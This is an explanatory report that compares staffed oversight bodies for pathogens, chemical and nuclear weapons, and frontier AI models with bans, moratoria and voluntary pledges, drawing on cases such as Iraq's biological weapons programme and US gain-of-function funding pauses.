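# Staffed oversight of biotechnology and AI: inspectors, reviewers and auditors compared with bans and pledges

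## What oversight bodies do and who they are

Oversight bodies employ people to check how others handle a dangerous technology. In biotechnology, their staff inspect laboratories that hold deadly pathogens, review risky experiments before scientists start them, and check orders for synthetic DNA. In artificial intelligence (AI), where most such bodies are a few years old, staff test new models and examine the companies that build them. Some oversight bodies are government agencies that can stop a laboratory's work, while others are nonprofits that have only the power a company grants them.

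Governments and companies can also limit a danger more cheaply by banning an activity, suspending it, or promising to abstain from it. A ban costs little to write and, at least in principle, spares everyone from judging individual cases. But it does not provide a way to detect breaches, and it gives up whatever good the activity would have done. Staffed oversight addresses both problems, but it requires paying salaries every year, and its results are hard to measure because success mostly means that accidents do not happen.

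### Pathogens and experiments

Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release from work with biological agents. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of those agents and related materials and knowledge. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the US Congress's audit office, makes much the same distinction. A technician who handles a sample inside an enclosed cabinet, so that no droplets escape, is practising biosafety. An FBI background check on that technician before the laboratory grants access to anthrax bacteria is biosecurity. A laboratory can do well at one and badly at the other, because airtight rooms do not stop an authorised employee from stealing a vial.

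Select agents are the pathogens and toxins on a US legal list, which only registered laboratories may hold. The list had 63 entries in December 2025, including the anthrax bacterium and the poison ricin, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), the joint office of the US health and agriculture departments that enforces it. The list grew out of a 1995 case in which a microbiologist misrepresented the reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. Such organisms were easy to obtain legally at the time. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to draw up a list and control transfers, and it strengthened the rules after the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people.

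In the broad sense, gain-of-function research covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains. The political dispute is about the small part of this research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The standard example is a pair of projects, public since 2011, on how H5N1 bird flu might spread by the respiratory route.

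The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) contains the current official definition of "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and it has two parts. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- worse harm from the agent
- a weakened immune response or vaccine
- resistance to treatment, or escape from detection
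- greater stability, transmissibility or ability to disperse
- a changed range of hosts or of tissues that the agent infects
- a more susceptible host population
- the re-creation of an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the result must be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

Someone has to judge whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of widening a virus's host range, because this can't be looked up the way the presence of a select agent in a freezer can.

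### Models and companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the systems built on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art, as measured on a broad set of capability tests. A model therefore leaves the category once newer ones overtake it, even though its own abilities haven't changed, whereas anthrax can stay on its list for decades.

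An inspection is a visit by officials with legal authority to check a site against binding rules. For example, staff of the Federal Select Agent Program inspect university laboratories, sometimes unannounced. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, according to its *About Us* page.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. One common kind of evaluation measures "uplift", which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Methods for this are still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments on draft practices until February 22, 2027.

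An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. If an AI company has announced that it will not release a model until certain safeguards are in place, an auditor would read internal records and interview staff to find out whether the company kept to that. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing the model alone cannot settle such questions, because harm can also come from poor information security or from a model that the company uses only internally. Several of them work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so their argument is partly advocacy. Their point about internal use still seems right, because tests of a public product cannot reveal what a company does with an unreleased one.

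### Four instruments

A permanent ban forbids an activity with no end date. A moratorium halts it temporarily, by order or agreement. A pledge is a public promise of restraint or good practice that no authority enforces. An oversight body has staff who carry out checks, and a ban, moratorium or pledge can exist with or without one.

A weapons treaty can ban weapons with or without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids chemical weapons and created an organisation that sends inspectors to chemical plants.

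Moratoria need some administration even when no one creates a body to run them. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Officials at one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to work out which projects the pause covered, and they sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some people still argue that the pause should have covered US-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria.

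A recent example of a pledge is the voluntary AI safety pact that President Trump unveiled in September 2026 after a meeting with executives of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). A pledge can include an outside auditor without any change in the law. The auditor cannot punish a company that breaks its pledge, but can make the breach known.

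A body with staff can also work without a ban. The select agent program lets laboratories study anthrax and smallpox if they register and submit to inspection. The reasoning is that this research has produced vaccines, diagnostics and treatments that a ban would have prevented.

Governments combine bans with review. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive money, but only after an independent review body has examined the proposal and made a recommendation. Until the review process is in place, an earlier suspension of funding stays in force. These rules do not cover institutions that take no federal money, but the government "strongly encourages" them to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that not doing so may count against them if they apply for funds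 later.

### The working cycle

Whatever their field, oversight bodies work through roughly the same seven steps. Laboratory inspectors can usually complete the round. AI testers often cannot.

1. Decide whom the rules cover. Any US facility that works with a select agent must register. AI overseers need a threshold instead, such as a model's distance from the state of the art or, in the European Union, the amount of computation that went into training it.

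2. Obtain access. A registered laboratory has to admit inspectors, with or without notice. AI testers mostly negotiate: in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The public rarely sees the terms of such contracts.

3. Examine. Inspectors compare a laboratory's containment, security, training and record of reporting with the regulations. At an AI company, evaluators set the model tasks that bear on cyberattacks or on biological and chemical weapons, and auditors go through documents and talk to employees.

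4. Report. Inspectors send the laboratory a list of what they found wrong. An AI company often has a say in its own report, since developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

5. Require correction. The select agent program can order a laboratory to fix a violation. British and US government testers have found safety problems in AI models that the developers then dealt with before release, but neither government's testers could have compelled them to.

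6. Impose a sanction. A laboratory can lose its registration in whole or in part, and serious cases go to investigators who can seek fines or to the FBI, which can lead to criminal penalties. For AI companies the answer depends on the place. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, while a tester who works under a voluntary agreement can at most publish or walk away.

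7. Learn from incidents. Laboratories must promptly report any theft, loss or release of a select agent, down to a needlestick or an animal bite, and the program then helps them prevent a repeat. AI companies have less settled habits here, though NIST has turned to the subject with a set of key practices for responding to incidents during training and testing.

Incident reporting is incomplete even in biology. Reporting duties vary with the organism and the funding source, and no single US database collects all laboratory incidents, as the Congressional Research Service notes. These gaps make it hard to estimate how often a modified virus might escape.

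### The main bodies

| Body | Country or region | Function | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | United States | Registers and inspects laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins | Bioterrorism Act of 2002 and the select agent regulations |
| National Institutes of Health, with local biosafety committees | United States | NIH sets the rules; committees at each institution review experiments | Conditions attached to NIH funding |
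| Health and Safety Executive | Great Britain | Inspects workplaces, including laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens or genetically modified organisms | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and regulations under it |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | International | Inspects chemical sites and verifies the destruction of weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | International | Inspects nuclear material and facilities | Its statute, and safeguards agreements with states |
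| Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | International | Organises meetings and collects states' declarations; has no inspectors | Decisions of the convention's member states |
| AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | Tests frontier models and researches safeguards | No statute of its own; agreements with companies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | United States | Tests models for national-security risks and develops guidelines | Voluntary agreements with companies |
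| EU AI Office | European Union | Supervises providers of general-purpose AI models | EU AI Act |
| METR and similar nonprofit evaluators | Mainly United States | Test what AI models can do and review companies' safety claims | None; agreements with companies |

The US testing centre has changed its name twice, which makes its documents confusing to search. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Its website is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, presumably because of the September 2026 executive order that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The abbreviation CAISI is still common, including in NIST's announcements.

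The legal basis column matters most to anyone designing or funding such a body, because the legal basis largely determines who can escape its oversight. Statutes have the widest reach, but those governing US laboratory work are narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on the subject with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent rules.

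NIH fills part of that gap by attaching conditions to its funding. An institution that accepts NIH funds for research with engineered genetic material must follow the NIH rules for all such research, and a local panel, the institutional biosafety committee, reviews and approves the work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would extend the rules to biohazards in general and apply them to all of an institution's work with biohazards if it receives any NIH funding. The rules would still not cover a company that never applies for a grant. This is a large exception, since about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

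CAISI, its British counterpart and METR need a developer's consent to examine anything it has not released. They don't need consent to test a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have been published, because anyone can download it. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026. Among the AI bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office has statutory authority to request documents that a company does not want to share.

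## Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

Governments have outlawed or restricted biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in broadly similar language but staffed the three regimes very differently. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 member states and no organisation to implement it. A support unit with four posts arranges its meetings, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Most states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

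The budgets differ as much as the headcounts. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, put the cost of the biological treaty's meetings and support unit at about $2.1 million for 2023. The OPCW's budget for 2026 is more than forty times as large (OPCW, 2025). The IAEA's total budget also covers reactor safety and medicine, so its spending on verification is the fairer comparison.

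| Treaty | Body | Staff | Annual budget | Of which verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Implementation Support Unit | 4 posts | About $2.1 million (2023) | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW | About 500 | €82.9 million (2026) | €33.2 million |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA | About 2,500, a few hundred of them inspectors | $417.1 million (2022) | $164.3 million |

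### The biological ban

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids making or holding germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It bans no organism outright, so a vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria but a weapons plant may not, even if both use the same kind of tanks.

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left it to governments to check compliance. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes an early conference document under which the treaty would rest on "national rather than on international means of verification". A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto the request. Since 1986 members have also agreed to submit annual reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine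 plants. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted in one year was 113, from about 60% of members. The treaty's support unit collects the reports but has no mandate to check them.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official text of the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s, at about the time it joined the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly that it suspected a breach of the treaty, but no one had the right to inspect the site.

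Outsiders learned the scale of the largest biological weapons programme in history mainly from people who left it, starting with the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989. The convention's own procedures contributed nothing to the programme's discovery. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. American and Russian scientists then traced the Sverdlovsk victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

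#### The protocol that failed

In the early 1990s a group of government experts known as VEREX studied 21 possible checks, from reading scientific publications to interviewing staff on site. They concluded that combining some of them could strengthen the treaty. Negotiators then spent years on a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. According to Revill, they had in mind about 250 staff carrying out about 100 visits and inspections a year for $30 million ($53 million in 2023 prices), which is less than the OPCW's budget.

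The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed, but the United States was not the only obstacle. The rules for investigations had already caused what one participant called "lengthy and acrimonious debates". Members did not formally discuss verification again for two decades.

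#### The working group in late 2026

A working group of the member states has been meeting since 2023 to agree on ways to strengthen the convention, including "compliance and verification". It decides by consensus, so a single government can block its report. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports the support unit's calculation that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, by the end of the August 2026 session. That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because the remaining text contains the hardest disputes and every provisional agreement lapses if the whole report fails.

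Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as another deep dispute, and reports progress on a proposed body to review new science. The group opened its final session on December 7, 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for agreement that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

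Even if members agreed to the draft, it would not create inspectors. It proposes another working group on verification, and delegates were still arguing in August about what that group might discuss. The draft would also enlarge the support unit, but delegates left the number of new staff blank when they approved that paragraph in February (CBW Events, 2026). Members could not even agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure for the December 2025 annual meeting, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

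President Trump proposed another route in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, noted that nothing had followed by early December 2025. Fluegel saw the speech as useful mainly because the United States had long resisted verification proposals. Specialists in the treaty disagree about how much AI could help, and none of them expects it to solve the verification problem alone.

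### The chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids members to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Verification begins with each state declaring its weapons, its former weapons plants, and the civilian factories that handle chemicals with a possible weapons use. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them.

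In a routine inspection, an OPCW team visits a declared site and checks whether the declaration is true. At plants that destroy weapons, inspectors watch the work and count what goes in. At a civilian factory, they compare the equipment and production records with the government's declaration, and they may take samples. Most civilian plants get two to five days' notice, depending on the chemicals. The OPCW has approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

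Routine inspections cannot find a secret factory, because inspectors visit only declared sites. The treaty therefore also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice that a team is coming. It can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the team enters, but it cannot refuse the inspection.

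No government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments probably fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and a retaliatory request to inspect their own sites. The power to request an inspection may deter some cheating even when no one uses it, though nobody has a good way to measure that.

#### Declared weapons and undeclared ones

On July 7, 2023, the United States destroyed the last chemical munition in its declared stockpile, at a depot in Kentucky. With that, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Neither of the other two regimes has produced such a concrete result.

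But the figure covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and possibly more than a thousand. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by mid-2014. An OPCW team then examined the declaration and kept finding discrepancies, such as traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. A joint UN and OPCW investigation concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun.

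The inspectors can't fairly be blamed for all of this. They knew early on that the declaration was unreliable and reported it for a decade, but they could not make the Assad government answer. After that government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate. The OPCW set up a special fund for the Syrian work in November 2025 and put €438,498 into it for 2026. It expects voluntary contributions to pay for most of the mission, which is one of its most important investigations. At the time, 32 member states were also behind on their regular payments.

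Russia is a more troubling case. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile, some 40,000 tonnes. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that the Soviet Union developed and Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. States without the weapons must put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system that works rather like bookkeeping. The operator of each plant records what it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then measure the actual stock and calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

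material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A plant that opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg should end the year with 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg may be due to theft or measurement error. The IAEA's benchmark for concern is 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. Large plants are harder to check this way, because a 1% error at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits.

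Iraq got around IAEA inspections in the 1980s. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and correctly found the declared material in order. In other buildings on the same site, and at sites the inspectors never saw, Iraq was working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency could in theory demand a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had little information that would have prompted it to do so. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

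The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past work. More than 140 states now have the protocol in force. Syria did not have it in force when it secretly built a reactor. The IAEA failed to detect the reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

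The IAEA has also caught a country cheating. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples from the site indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had detected the false declaration, but the governments behind them failed to agree on an effective response, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

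### How inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons

The best evidence about biological inspection comes from Iraq, where the Security Council imposed inspections after the 1991 war. Under Resolution 687, Iraq had to declare its biological weapons and let the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspect any site the commission chose. Iraq answered that it had no biological weapons. In August 1991 it admitted to some military research, which it later described as the work of ten people.

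The usual methods revealed little at first. Governments passed on tips about suspicious sites, but none of these sites belonged to the programme, according to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. In September 1991 inspectors visited Al Hakam, a desert plant that was Iraq's main factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq described it as a future producer of vaccines and animal feed. The inspectors noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak business case, but their samples came back negative, and they assumed that the plant's poor containment ruled out work with dangerous germs.

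In late 1994 UNSCOM went back over its files and tried to balance Iraq's purchases against their declared uses. The crucial item was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a compilation of UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists, contains the figures:

1. An Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said that it was for diagnostic tests in hospitals.
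2. By Iraq's own account, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. The imports would have lasted them at least 195 years.
3. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years. Hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kg in that time, which leaves about 38,000 kg, or 97% of the order, without a plausible purpose.
4. Hospitals buy medium in packs of up to 1 kg, since it spoils quickly once open. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg, which suit industrial production.
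5. The order left out the types that hospitals use most. The types it did include were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. A mistake might explain the large quantity, but not why the packaging and the choice of product also pointed towards a weapons factory. The Middle East Policy Council gives nearly the same account of the shipment.

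UNSCOM's inspectors also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and learned that Iraq had bought four machines that could fill weapons with bacteria. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order especially virulent anthrax strains. The inspectors confronted the government in February 1995. Iraq denied everything and submitted another false declaration in March, but on July 1 it admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam.

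Iraq still denied having put biological agents into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then declared 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs filled with biological agents, and said it had secretly destroyed them all in 1991. It also named two production sites that the inspectors had not suspected. They had visited one of them, a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, several times and judged it legitimate. Inspectors from the chemical team had supervised the destruction of dozens of empty biological bombs in 1991 without realising what the black stripes on some of them meant.

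About 2,160 kg of Iraq's growth medium remained unaccounted for, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. UNMOVIC nevertheless found no evidence that Iraq had resumed biological weapons work after 1991, and suggested that inspections and sanctions together may have deterred it. In 1998 UNSCOM's permanent biological monitoring group had only 11 inspectors, who covered 91 declared sites and more than 1,300 pieces of tagged equipment.

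### Can anyone verify a biological ban?

The comparison does not show that the biological ban failed in the Soviet Union for lack of inspectors, or that 250 of them would have fixed it, because biological weapons are harder to track than nuclear or chemical ones. Bomb-grade uranium does not occur in nature, takes a large plant to make, and does not multiply. Chemical arsenals weigh hundreds or thousands of tonnes. Bacteria grow from a single vial, and a crew can kill a whole tank of them before inspectors arrive, so counting them as the IAEA counts plutonium would be pointless. In Iraq, inspectors had to account for the growth medium used to feed the bacteria instead.

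Governments were presumably more willing to pay for inspectors where they expected inspection to work. If so, some of the difference in results comes from the weapons rather than the inspectors, and would remain if staffing were equal.

Those who consider biological verification infeasible start their argument with dual use. Teams making a medicine and teams making a weapon can use the same equipment and much of the same science, as Fluegel explains, so an observer cannot immediately tell them apart. At Al Dawrah, for example, a real vaccine plant needed little more than a few new walls to start making botulinum toxin.

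The number of possible sites is another problem. Revill cites a count of 51 maximum-containment laboratories in operation and 18 more planned or under construction, in a total of 27 countries. About half of them are smaller than a tennis court, and many more laboratories work at lower containment levels. Inspectors who concentrated on high-containment laboratories would have missed Al Hakam, which had hardly any containment. A hundred visits a year would cover very few of the possible sites, and a clean report on a state that was breaking the treaty could do harm by reassuring everyone else.

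Supporters of verification reply that this sets the wrong standard. Revill concedes that the evidence will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt and governments will have to make a political judgement. On this view, a verification system should make cheating riskier and more expensive by combining weak signals, as VEREX proposed. A secretive military laboratory that publishes nothing does not prove that a country has a weapons programme, but if the country also buys equipment through front companies and refuses to answer questions, other governments have good reason to press it. Some tools have improved since the 1990s. Commercial satellites can now pick out details 30 centimetres across, and genetic analysis can help trace where a microbe came from.

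Supporters can also argue that a weapons programme needs far more than research, including production tanks, filling machines, test ranges and people who know about them. In January 1991, before the Soviet Union admitted anything, American and British experts used Pasechnik's information when they toured four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the visitors left convinced they had seen it. As for commercial secrets, chemical companies have lived with OPCW inspections since 1997.

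Whether supporters or sceptics of inspection are right depends largely on the size of the programme that inspectors have to find. Supporters have the better case when a state wants a military arsenal, because both Iraq and the Soviet Union built operations too large to disguise completely from trained visitors. No inspectorate that anyone has proposed would reliably find a small group with a few flasks, so the sceptics are right about that case.

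Iraq is a favorable case for supporters of inspections. UNSCOM worked in a defeated country under sanctions and could arrive without notice, yet it still needed four years and a defector to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. A treaty inspectorate would have weaker powers and would face governments that could withdraw from the treaty.

The ban has some value even without inspectors. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. That is plausible but hard to test, since armies may also avoid such weapons because they are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect their own side.

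The method that worked in Iraq took little effort compared with visiting every laboratory. It required import records, a reasonable estimate of legitimate demand, and a few people with time to compare the two. A small team of analysts could try the same for all 189 members, but only if governments handed over their trade data, which the convention does not require.

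## Moratoria, funding bans and voluntary pledges

Scientists or a government can halt research within days, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. Someone must then decide which projects have to stop, check that they have stopped, and decide when they may resume. Most recent AI pledges do not assign these tasks to anyone. In American biology, officials have usually ended a halt by replacing it with a review process.

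### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

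No authority enforced this moratorium, yet there is no record of anyone breaking it. Few laboratories could do the work at the time, their leaders knew one another, and the halt lasted only seven months.

The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed there that most experiments could resume if containment matched the risk. Low-risk experiments would need little more than ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones would need sealed rooms and bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside. The participants also thought that a few experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

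NIH turned these principles into rules for its grantees in 1976, and research institutions set up the local panels that became today's institutional biosafety committees. The rules have lasted nearly fifty years, and NIH says the draft policy to replace them would strengthen the committees' role.

Breaches could stay hidden even when the rules were written down. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the rat insulin gene and used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it that September.

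### The 2014 funding pause

The White House ordered the 2014 pause after years of argument about the H5N1 bird flu experiments and a run of unrelated accidents at government laboratories, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The pause applied to new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. The White House asked scientists with existing or private funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

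In December 2017 Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS (*The New York Times*, *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, 2017). MERS shows why exemptions were necessary. Ordinary mice do not catch the disease, so scientists may adapt the virus to mice before testing a vaccine in them. The purpose is defensive, but the adaptation makes the virus more dangerous to a mammal, which is what the pause was meant to prevent.

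The pause had no end date. The White House issued guidance for a new review process in January 2017, but NIH did not lift the pause until the health department had written its own version eleven months later, in December. The remaining eleven projects therefore waited more than three years. No other department produced a review process under that guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

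### Executive Order 14292

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service notes that a stricter review policy from the previous administration was due to take effect the next day. The July 2026 policy that followed the order contains nearly the same seven outcomes, but also covers experiments that make animals or plants, not only people, more susceptible to an agent.

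NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a June 18 notice to grantees, set out how the agency would comply. NIH would end support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. Unlike in 2014, it would not consider requests for exceptions. Grantees had twelve days to review their work and report any project that NIH had missed.

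Staff and leaders at NIH then disagreed about how to draw up the list. The leaders had asked the infectious disease institute for projects that could meet the definition, but its staff removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the removals inappropriate because others were supposed to make the final decision later.

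That approach is defensible as a precaution, but it affected a lot of research. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is an unlikely cause of catastrophe, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. It probably accounted for so many of the suspensions because its researchers often study drug resistance, which is one of the seven outcomes.

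The administration missed its own deadlines:

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the rules on screening DNA orders | August 3, 2025 | The White House released a policy on November 5, 2026 |
| Replace the policy on high-risk research | September 2, 2025 | The White House science office approved one on July 20, 2026 |
| Produce a strategy for research without federal money | November 1, 2025 | In July 2026 the government said a working group would explore the options |
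| Issue guidance to research institutions | November 17, 2026 | Institutions were still waiting for NIH's guidance in late November |

For a long time outsiders could not tell how late the first two were. In a report of July 16, 2026, the Congressional Research Service had not been able to determine whether the science office had completed either task, according to Legis1 (2026). It is a bad sign for a ban when Congress's own researchers cannot find out whether the agency in charge has done its work. The science office approved the new research policy four days after that report, more than ten months late. The Congressional Research Service's updated *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), dated November 16, covers both policies.

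The July policy made the prohibition permanent. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director described it as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects are waiting for guidance from the agencies and for the new review body, which was due by October 18. The policy gives the deadline for the guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another, and NIH uses the shorter. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still included the guidance among items to watch. By then some scientists had waited well over a year to hear whether their work was dangerous.

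### Mirror bacteria

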